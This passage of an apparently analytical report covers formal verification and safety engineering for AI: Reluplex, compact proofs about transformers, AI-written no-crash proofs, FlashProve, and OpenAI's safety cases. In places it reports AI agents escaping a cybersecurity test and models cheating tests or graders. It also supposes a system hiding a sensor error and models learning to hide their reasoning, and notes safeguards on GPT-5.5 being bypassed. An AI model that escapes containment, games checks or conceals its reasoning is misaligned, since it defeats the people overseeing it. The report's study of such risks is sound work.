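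HACMS also showed why such proofs are rare. One of its components was seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann (2026) reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. She hopes AI will do most of this work, and opens her appeal for applicants with Carlini's talk about how easily models now find flaws. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 tasks, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, but only 27 per cent in another.

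That benchmark gave the models specifications, but real software usually comes without one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann says that as proofs become easier to produce, the remaining risk shifts to the specification and the assumptions behind it. One part of the programme therefore builds tools that help people find gaps in a specification, for example by showing them surprising behaviour that it permits. Dalrymple thinks that during training a model will find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But if the model also writes the specification, it can choose an easy one, as the agent in DeepMind's coding experiment chose easy tests.

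The habit of demanding a specification has proved useful, even in arguments about systems that nobody can verify. It showed that the hospital had to decide what its reserve was for, and that a DNA machine needed a list more than a theory of disease. It also makes a safety claim easier to attack, since everyone can see what the claim leaves out. ARIA has made such attacks part of its cybersecurity projects. In each eight-week cycle, an outside red team attacks what the researchers have verified. A careful safety engineer could ask many of the same questions, but few people outside formal methods would have insisted on an answer precise enough for a computer to check.

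The expectation that a proof could cover an open-ended AI system has not held up well. Nobody has produced a world model that includes people and is accurate enough to support such a proof, and the main defender of guaranteed safe AI no longer claims that one could cover chatbots. She describes the proposal as a way to contain a powerful system and get useful work from it without changing its aims. By this report's definitions, that is closer to security than to alignment.

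Containment could still matter to someone who shares Soares's fear of a sudden jump in abilities, because a proof about the battery holds however capable the system becomes. The weak point is the meter, which reads 10 kWh too high. A more capable system is more likely to detect the error, and one with aims of its own might have a reason not to report it.

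## Jason Gross and Clark Barrett: from verifying neural networks to verifying software

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI requires proofs only about the controller that a language model designs, not about the model itself. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who co-wrote the proposal, had already helped prove properties of small neural networks that advise aircraft. Jason Gross came from a different branch of verification, in which people write long proofs with a computer's help. He later worked on proofs about transformers, the type of network behind language models. Both have since co-founded companies that use AI to verify ordinary software.

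### Two cases for every unit

Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, short for rectified linear units. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it on, unless it is negative, in which case the unit passes on 0:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The rest of such a network is addition and multiplication by constants. The simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear conditions, handles that part efficiently but can't handle the bend at zero. A solver can remove the bend by treating each side as a separate linear case. The unit is active and passes on z when z is at least 0, and it is inactive and passes on 0 when z is at most 0.

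Take a network with two units that does the same job as the three-line program in the opening section, which removes a number's minus sign:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose someone claims that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. The solver looks for a counterexample, which means an x in that range with an output above 1. There are four cases:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible x | Output | Can the output exceed 1? |
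|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 | No |

No case contains a counterexample, so the claim is true for every x in the range. The interval calculation that Gowal's group used at DeepMind could not prove this. It bounds each unit separately, between 0 and 1, so it allows an output of up to 2 even though the two units are never large together.

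Splitting is exact, but each extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

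Reluplex, the solver they built, puts off splitting for as long as it can:

1. It represents each unit by two numbers, the sum going in and the value coming out, and at first ignores the ReLU rule that connects them.
2. It uses simplex to look for numbers that satisfy all the linear conditions, including the condition that the claim is false.
3. It picks a unit whose two numbers break the rule, such as −2 going in and 3 coming out, and corrects one of them. This may upset other numbers, which it then repairs in turn.
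4. If repairs don't settle a unit, it splits that unit into its two cases and tries each one.

If all the numbers eventually agree, they describe a real counterexample. If the solver shows that no such numbers exist in any of the cases, it has proved the claim. Many units never need splitting. In the small network above, x being at least 0.5 already means that one unit is active and the other inactive.

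Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. The networks take as input the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder, and output either "no conflict" or advice to turn. Reluplex proved, among other things, that a network always reports no conflict when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. It also certified robustness for certain inputs by proving that small changes to them do not alter the advice. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

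The proofs were possible because engineers know what each input means. They can write "far enough away" as an inequality about distance, but nobody can write "contains a panda" as an inequality about pixels. As with the hospital's battery, the proofs don't cover a faulty sensor. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle hide a counterexample.

The technique is still far from covering the systems that worry alignment researchers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying the convolutional networks often used on images, still cites the aircraft networks as the sign that Reluplex could work on real networks. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody has a short list of inequalities that describes good behaviour for it.

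### Understanding a network to shorten a proof

Gross's training was in proof assistants, programs in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step. He says on his home page that he developed Fiat Cryptography, verified code for the large-number arithmetic behind most secure internet connections. He also says he has reported more bugs in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, than anyone else, and that he joined its development team to help deal with them. In his 2020 doctoral thesis, he argued that proof assistants were systematically too slow, and that verified security would need much faster ways to produce and check proofs.

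He then worked on verifying transformers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 paper he co-wrote, describes the approach. It uses mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a network computes its answers internally, in the hope that this knowledge makes a proof about the network shorter.

A made-up example shows why it might. Suppose a small transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should name the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs would prove exactly how often it is right. This proof is valid but long, and with ten numbers it would take more than a billion billion runs.

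Now suppose a researcher looks inside the model and finds that it gives each number a score that rises with the number's size, then answers mainly by copying the number with the highest score. Transformers turn such scores into shares of attention. If the largest number's score beats each of the other three by at least m, its share is at least

1 / (1 + 3 exp(−m)).

For m = 5, this is 98 per cent of the attention. The researcher can check the gap by comparing 63 pairs of neighbouring scores. They can then go through a 64 × 64 table of how strongly each number supports each answer, to show that the remaining 2 per cent can't change the result. These checks, about 4,200 in total, replace nearly 17 million runs.

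If the scores for 41 and 42 are too close together, the short proof can't cover inputs where those are the two largest numbers, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the model has. Getting a strong guarantee from a short proof therefore requires an explanation that captures nearly everything the model does. This also makes the proof a demanding test of the explanation, because a plausible but wrong one would leave large gaps in what the proof covers.

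This kind of research is closer to alignment than anything else Gross or Barrett has worked on, because someone who fears a model is hiding its aims needs reliable explanations of what happens inside it. But a large model has many small effects that nobody can explain. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each, so its bounds get looser with each layer, as they did in the interval calculations. The example also has an exact specification, since everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest.

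### From fuzz tests to proofs

In 2025 Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, a machine-learning engineer, founded Theorem, according to the start-up investor Y Combinator. Gross told VentureBeat that the company specialised in scaling up the oversight of software, rather than applying verification to mathematics.

Theorem's largest public result so far is a joint project with Anthropic. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) appeared on 22 October with 15 authors, including both of Theorem's founders and Nicholas Carlini. It proposes proving that software doesn't contain flaws, because AI can now easily find and exploit them, a problem Carlini had described to security researchers that March.

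The project built on fuzzing, in which a testing tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries, the shared pieces of code that other programs rely on. RBC-Ukraine, drawing on a report by Interesting Engineering, describes how Claude turned these tests into proofs:

1. Claude took an existing fuzz test and rewrote it as a precise specification.
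2. It wrote a proof that the library's compiled machine code met that specification.
3. Rocq, running independently of Claude, checked the proof.
4. Where the code had a bug, Claude fixed it and proved the repaired version correct.

A fuzz test shows that a program did not crash on the inputs somebody tried. The specification has the form

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally,

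which rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. The number of such inputs is more than 150 million digits long, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them. Claude proved the property for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, in 123 libraries.

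The work also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One was in an image decoder, and triggering it took about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory. Another was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its allotted memory. A third was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

The total in the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, works out at about 750,000 lines for each entry point. That is too many for people to read, but they don't have to if Rocq checks the proofs correctly and in a reasonable time. Gross had spent years finding Rocq's bugs and arguing that checkers like it were too slow, so his skills carried over unusually directly. It is unclear how much of the result depended on him, because the post has 14 other authors.

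The guarantees cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs that include all their library code, running in a simplified mathematical model of Linux. Most ordinary servers and many personal computers use a different processor design, x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that x86 is notably harder to model. His firm, Zellic, and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first proof to cover a common type of x86 program from start to finish. Someone who runs one of the 123 libraries on an x86 server can benefit from the bug fixes, but the proofs don't apply to that machine.

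Not crashing is also a weak requirement. A decompression library that returned an empty file every time would meet it. A stronger specification for compression is

decompress(compress(d)) = d for all data d smaller than 1 GB.

A compression library called lean-zip comes with a machine-checked proof of this. The blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack it over a weekend, with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it reportedly found one in the supporting software that every program written in Lean, another proof assistant, needs to run. The proof relied on that software being correct.

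### When proofs become cheap

Machines now write proofs with a small fraction of the human work they used to take. The proofs for the operating-system core seL4 took decades of combined expert work. In February 2026 Theorem reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements in a verification textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human effort, a job it estimated would take 2.75 person-years by hand. In August Claude produced a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

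Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit this work well even though they often make things up, because a proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine carefully, so the model doesn't need to be reliable.

Barrett is relying on the same trend. Metz, a New York Times reporter, describes him as co-founder and co-chief executive of &Truth, a company in Palo Alto that is building AI to verify software in Lean. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and companies like &Truth hope to cut this to hours or days. Barrett points to AI's recent results in mathematics and says, "We can apply the same formal methods to verifying software." Metz reports no results from &Truth. Anthropic, OpenAI and several start-ups are trying to do the same.

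Metz goes on to describe a difficulty that the comparison with mathematics leaves out, which is that someone first has to write down how the software should behave. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before anyone proved it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make much the same point as Ammann, that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells help with both, but an experiment at Anthropic supports their claim.

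In December 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well AI finds logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Programmers often leave these rules, called invariants, unwritten. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the researchers collected 21 known bugs from four widely used programs and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model had three attempts at each bug and succeeded if it produced an input on which the old and fixed versions gave different results. In one set of trials it saw only the code, and in the other the researchers also told it the invariant.

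| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution (working through the program's paths as formulas) | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 from reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

An informal correctness proof is a written argument that code follows its rules, which no proof checker has verified. This method found every bug when the model was given the rule, but did worse than ordinary code review when it wasn't, perhaps because it is hard to write a proof without a specific claim to prove.

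The jump from 8 to 21 probably exaggerates how much a specification helps. The researchers told the model which rule the code had broken, and so revealed that a bug existed and roughly what kind it was. A programmer who writes a hundred rules doesn't know which of them, if any, the code breaks.

The most striking new bugs were in tools that enforce rules on other programs. Informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program can safely run inside the core of Linux. They also revealed dozens in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. In one case, the compiler accepted code that used memory the program had already released.

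### Who still needs a verification expert?

Skill at steering a proof assistant through thousands of small steps is quickly losing its value, while judgement about what to prove has become more valuable because people can now prove far more. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, which a verification expert wrote when Anthropic's coding agent was new, reported that the agent could complete many complex steps alone but still needed him as a "project manager". Zellic also planned from the start to combine AI models with guidance from human experts. A later Galois post, *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, claims that AI makes verification much easier for non-experts.

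The work on the 123 libraries fits both accounts. Its specifications came from fuzz tests, which ordinary software engineers can write. But somebody also had to describe the processor and Linux mathematically, and a mistake there could make all 180 million lines irrelevant to a real computer. A good engineer without training in formal methods could use the finished system, but would have had great trouble designing it or spotting such a mistake.

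This advantage may not last. In Anthropic's test, an early model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 1 of the 21 bugs through code review without being told the rule. Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement could be memory, because newer models, when asked, recalled most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. But on the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found 0, 1 and 5. The models are therefore getting better at working out unwritten rules, which experts were expected to keep doing themselves.

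An expert can still give people a reason to trust a model's work, which the model can't do for itself. If a model writes the program, the specification and the proof, someone who doesn't trust the model has to read the specification and notice what it leaves out. Verification researchers have practised this more than almost anyone.

### Proving which model answered

Anthropic has also used formal proof on a question about the models themselves. A customer who sends a question to an AI company can't tell which model answered it. The company might have used a cheaper one, or an intruder might have altered the reply. Outside evaluators similarly can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

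FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The company first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to each reply, and anyone can check that proof against the commitment. The team used Lean to prove three properties of this protocol:

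- **Completeness:** an honest company can always convince the checker.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest one has practically no chance of getting a false claim accepted.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns nothing else, such as the weights.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports the prototype's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) is nearly 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

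Few companies would pay that for every reply, but spot checks would be much cheaper. If an auditor demanded proofs for one reply in a thousand, costs would rise by roughly 7 per cent. If the company had secretly used another model for 1 per cent of its replies, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This assumes the company had to commit to its replies before learning which ones the auditor would check.

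Some parts of FlashProve have not been formally verified. The research paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code are three separate versions, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match, so someone has to check by reading the Lean statements by hand. The checker for everyday use, written in C++, agreed with a slower, verified checker on every test, but those tests don't prove that it is correct. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs either. A bug there shouldn't make a false claim pass a sound checker, but it could leak information that the company wants to keep secret.

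FlashProve can certify that a particular model wrote a reply, but not that the reply is true or harmless, so a model that lies to its users would still get a valid certificate. The system could still help with alignment indirectly, because an evaluator's findings are more useful if people know that the model in use is the one that was evaluated.

The same is true of verified software. It is security work because it mainly protects computers from attackers, including AI agents that try to break out of a test environment. It comes closer to alignment when an AI system writes the software. A company that doesn't trust a model's motives can still accept its code if a checker confirms that the code meets a specification people have read, because the check doesn't depend on those motives. But the specification has to rule out any harmful behavior the model might build into the code. For example,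 a library proven never to crash could still hand over every file to anyone who sends it a secret password.

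## Heidy Khlaaf: hazard analysis at OpenAI and the criticism that followed

Heidy Khlaaf also trained in program verification, but the main skill she brought to OpenAI was hazard analysis, which doesn't require proofs. She was a senior systems safety engineer there from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. OpenAI was then developing Codex, a language model that writes code, and she helped work out what could go wrong when other people used it.

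Khlaaf had already audited software for systems that can kill people, including drones and large nuclear power plants, according to *Heidy Khlaaf*, her AI Now Institute biography. The biography also lists two of the standards she worked to: IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and DO-178C, which covers aircraft software. She is now chief AI scientist at the institute, a policy research organisation that often criticises AI companies.

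### One hazard from start to finish

Hazard analysis works back from possible accidents to their causes. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues adapted it for Codex in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). Safety engineers normally know roughly what a system can do before they ask how it might fail. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the group tested its abilities first.

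Khlaaf's verification training is easiest to see in these tests. The group graded requests in ordinary English using the kinds of properties found in formal specifications. These include requirements that something bad, such as a division by zero, never happens, that the program eventually finishes, and that simultaneous processes don't interfere with one another. Codex did fairly well with two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, and it never correctly coordinated simultaneous processes.

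The analysis then follows six steps. Take the hazard that Codex adds more bugs when the programmer's own code already contains one:

1. Define the system and its use. Here it is Codex as a service that returns code to outside users.
2. List the hazards by source. The group used six sources, including applications, alignment and economic effects. It put this hazard under alignment, because the programmer wants working code and gets something else.
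3. Trace causes and effects. A programmer using Copilot, an assistant built on Codex, asks it to improve some code without noticing a mistake. Suppose the code stores customers' passwords unencrypted and Copilot's addition does the same. Anyone who breaks in can then read them all.
4. Rate severity from 1 to 4 and likelihood from A to E. The group gave this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable.
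5. Assign controls. These were tools that scan code for weaknesses, further training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. The group expected them to bring the rating down to 2C.
6. Check that the controls work, in this case through red teaming and human evaluation of the model's output.

The rating determines who may accept the risk:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
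|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Stop | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

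At 2B, OpenAI would have to stop and fix the problem immediately, whereas at 2C its upper management could choose to accept it. The choice between the two ratings was a judgement, because Khlaaf and her colleagues did not always have the data to multiply the probability of an accident by its severity, as engineers usually do. They also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how far each control would lower a rating. They offered the example as a simplified illustration, so it does not reveal what OpenAI's managers decided about buggy code.

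Ratings also go out of date. The group gave 1E to the danger that Codex would help someone build a weapons system, because Codex could do only small, tightly specified tasks. That E does not apply to GPT-6 Astra, which combined newly found flaws into attacks on a well-protected browser.

An engineer from the nuclear industry could have carried out the six steps without knowing how to verify a program, but probably couldn't have run the tests of Codex's abilities. Her biography calls the framework "a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but this is her employer's claim. AI companies do now test what a model can do before they grade its risks, but they have been less keen on the long list of hazards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is, among other things, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Buggy code would probably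 not qualify, since programmers have always written bugs.

### Borrowed words and missing obligations

Khlaaf later ran the AI assurance team at Trail of Bits, Dan Guido's security firm. In March 2023 she complained of the "rampant co-opting and misuse of established terms", such as "safety" and "red teaming", in a post copied on upcarta's *Dr Heidy Khlaaf (هايدي خلاف)*. Using these terms carries obligations in the industries they came from, and she thinks AI companies have adopted the terms without the obligations.

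One obligation is to say where and how people will use the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A self-driving car may be safe on a dry motorway and dangerous on ice, so nobody can check a claim that it is safe without knowing the driving conditions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed borrowing the car industry's operational design domain, which states the conditions a system is built for.

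Another is to accept limits that somebody else has set. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe a risk threshold as the level of risk that a society or individual is willing to bear. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced such thresholds with their own tolerances, distorted by a supposed arms race and by speculation about human extinction, and they call this "safety revisionism". Writing about military AI, they conclude that general-purpose models used in defence must meet the established thresholds like any other system. The argument is strongest in defence because thresholds already exist there, which is not the case for a chatbot that helps with homework.

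The last obligation is independent assurance, meaning that someone other than the developer checks the evidence. In *ToB NTIA Comments*, submitted to a US government agency, Trail of Bits called for independence to be central to auditing. It added that without legal standards and enforceable thresholds, accountability can only mean holding developers to claims they have already made. In that case, an auditor could confirm that a company had met its own limit, but not that the limit was low enough. Trail of Bits also had something to gain, because it had started selling AI risk assessments in March 2023, as it announced in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023).

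Khlaaf's criticism is almost the opposite of that made by Wentworth, who thinks researchers avoid the hardest problems of alignment. She thinks worry about future catastrophes has crowded out safety methods that already work. After the Hugging Face break-in, she said "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped it well before the agents reached the company's data, a remark AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage. In an interview summarised in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said that talk of the models' autonomy or intent suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

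OpenAI's response supports her view of the engineering. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has since cut its training cluster off from the internet, a precaution that requires no theory of what the agents wanted. But her view of intent doesn't follow from this. Better containment would have held the agents whether or not they had aims of their own, and an alignment researcher would still want to know why they tried to get out.

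The break-in also exposes a weakness in her method, which can only control hazards that somebody has thought of. None of the hazards published for Codex in 2022 involved a model attacking the systems around it. The group acknowledged that the list was incomplete, and Codex could not have carried out such an attack anyway. Someone who kept the list up to date might have added this hazard in time, but nobody can be sure of doing that for a system more capable than they are.

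### Why AI companies say their case is different

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Two difficulties are that a general-purpose model has no single operating context and that a new capability has no failure history for estimating how often it will go wrong.

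Some arithmetic shows how serious the missing history is. Suppose the limit is one serious incident in every million tasks, so p = 0.000001. If the true rate were exactly p, the chance of getting through n independent tasks without an incident would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, testers need this chance to be under 0.05, which requires

n ≈ 3 / p = 3 million tasks without a serious incident.

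An aircraft manufacturer can gather that sort of record over years while the design barely changes, but an AI company would have to start again with each new model. The test tasks would also have to resemble the real ones, and nobody knows what millions of customers will ask for next year. Guided testing like that used by Uesato and colleagues could reduce the number of tasks, but the testers would need some idea of which situations are dangerous.

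Khlaaf accepted part of this in 2022, when she and her co-authors wrote that the hazards of machine-learning systems were often poorly understood. The difficulty is a good reason to distrust any precise failure rate for a new model, but a much weaker reason to let the developer choose the limit or judge the evidence alone. A government can set a limit, and an outsider can decide that a company has not shown it meets that limit, without either knowing the true rate. A company can also narrow the operating context by restricting what its model may do.

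### OpenAI's proposal against the three demands

The idea of a safety case for AI predated 2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In 2025 Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. In its post, published eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

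Two news reports give the details: The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and, from a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). Many of the guidelines would be familiar to Khlaaf from her earlier work:

| Practice in safety engineering | OpenAI's guideline |
|---|---|
| Keep records that nobody can alter after an accident | Store transcripts of what agents do in a tamper-proof form |
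| Give several people the power to stop work | Let senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each veto a training run |
| Make the system stop safely when people don't respond | Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time |
| Hold managers responsible for accidents | Include the safety case and the response to incidents in their performance reviews |
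| Test barriers under realistic conditions | Have models from frontier training runs try to escape their enclosures |

Other guidelines are alignment measures specific to AI. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating. They should also stop automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its thoughts.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that the full set would be a huge improvement on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on lists of risks, the same weakness that affects hazard analysis. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if its safeguards blocked it.

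OpenAI partly meets Khlaaf's demand for a defined context. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not use by staff or customers. A sealed training cluster is the context OpenAI can define best, because OpenAI controls everything the model can reach. By 18 November OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. This separates three contexts, but the third, public release, still includes nearly anything a customer might do.

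OpenAI's statements in favour of public limits have gone further than its practice. Its managers decide whether to accept the risk of a training run, much as the 2022 scheme left decisions on 2C hazards to upper management. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk from Californian and EU law, so lawmakers have a say in which risks count. OpenAI asked lawmakers to do more on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

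Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they said the limit was for society to decide, but did not specify how it would be enforced or what role governments might play. In September, InfoCom had reported that OpenAI did not intend its proposed international standards as a system for licensing or approving models.

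OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different companies' figures are hard to compare. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also measures a model's ability rather than its danger. A hazard analysis of a model in a hospital would look completely different from one of the same model in a sealed cluster, even though its perplexity would be the same.

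The vetoes in the September guidelines all belong to OpenAI's own managers, so they don't provide independent assurance. The evaluators OpenAI brought in that November come closer to providing it. thezvi reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. A safety case similarly breaks a large claim into smaller ones. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

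According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told The Intercept in September that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body might stop one company from writing lenient rules for itself, but unless outsiders have real power in it, the developers would still set the limits on their own products.

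## What carried over and what did not, across the cases

Here are short answers to the five questions from the opening section, for all eight cases.

| Case | What the post required | What they brought | Public result | Could someone without the training have done it? | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Anthropic | Testing models and advising on releases | Adaptive attacks and a reputation for scepticism | A joint study that broke twelve defences; a memo against releasing Mythos | Probably not the attacks on defences, but yes for the hunt for software bugs | Security and misuse safeguards |
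| Madry, OpenAI | Tests and limits for dangerous abilities | Worst-case testing | The first Preparedness Framework, which lists no authors | Probably | Mostly misuse safeguards |
| Kolter, OpenAI's board | Judging safety evidence part-time | Knowing what a test or proof covers | Two formal delays, details unknown | Any careful director could have asked for more data, but few could have judged it | Mostly misuse safeguards until the 2026 incidents |
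| DeepMind's group | Making language models behave well | Specifications and searches for rare failures | Contributions to Sparrow and watermarking | Largely, since colleagues did similar work | Alignment and misuse safeguards |
| Papernot and the British institute | Choosing grants; testing safeguards | Threat models and attacks from outside | 24 Canadian projects; British testing rules | Probably for the grants, unclear for the tests | Mostly misuse safeguards |
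| Academics in Safeguarded AI | Mathematical guarantees for AI in the physical world | Precise specifications | Tools and preparatory models, but no working system yet | Not the proofs | Containment, which is closer to security |
| Gross and Barrett | Proving software correct with AI | Proof assistants and solvers | No-crash proofs for 239 entry points (Gross); nothing yet from Barrett's company | They could use such a system but hardly design one | Security |
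| Khlaaf, OpenAI | Finding hazards in Codex | Hazard analysis and verification | A published framework | The six steps, but probably not the tests of ability | Several kinds, including alignment |

These researchers were hardest to replace when the new job resembled the old one. Few people could have broken twelve published defences or helped build a system that produced 180 million lines of proof. Substitutes are easier to imagine for writing a policy, choosing grants or sitting on a committee. Most of the work was about security or misuse, and the clearest alignment results, Sparrow and MONA, came from teams in which robustness researchers were a minority.

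### Testing and training against an attacker

Adaptive testing carried over better than any other method. Carlini, the British institute and ARIA's red teams all use it, but it now takes longer and depends more on who does it. A program can attack an image classifier by following the gradient of its error. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this works badly on language models because nobody has a formula for harmful text, and an attacker can't change a word by one hundredth as they can a pixel. They report that people working by hand found stronger attacks than software did, although the British institute's automated attack may have changed this.

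This change strengthens the claim about people, because who does the testing matters more when software can't do the searching. But testers can have the necessary ingenuity without a doctorate in adversarial robustness, and many people who are good at attacking language models have never written about attacks on images.

Testers also have to attack the repaired version, because a repair is a new defence. In 2026 the British institute got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute was unable to test the final version properly. Given the history of classifier defences, the developer's word was not enough to show that the repair worked.

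Threat models carried over too, but without the limit on attackers that had made them useful for comparing defences. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and say it at least let researchers compare methods numerically. Someone attacking a language model may type anything, and in some studies may also retrain the model. Allowing retraining in attacks on a classifier would be pointless, since the attacker could train it to give wrong answers. Without a limit, it is also hard to say what counts as an attack. If someone pastes in a harmful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text, but this doesn't reveal a new weakness.

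The threat model becomes relevant to alignment when the attacker is the training process itself. Developers often train a language model, as DeepMind trained Sparrow, to earn high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts people's judgements. Compare the two searches:

attacker: find the δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y)

developer: find the φ that maximises the average of R(answer from model φ)

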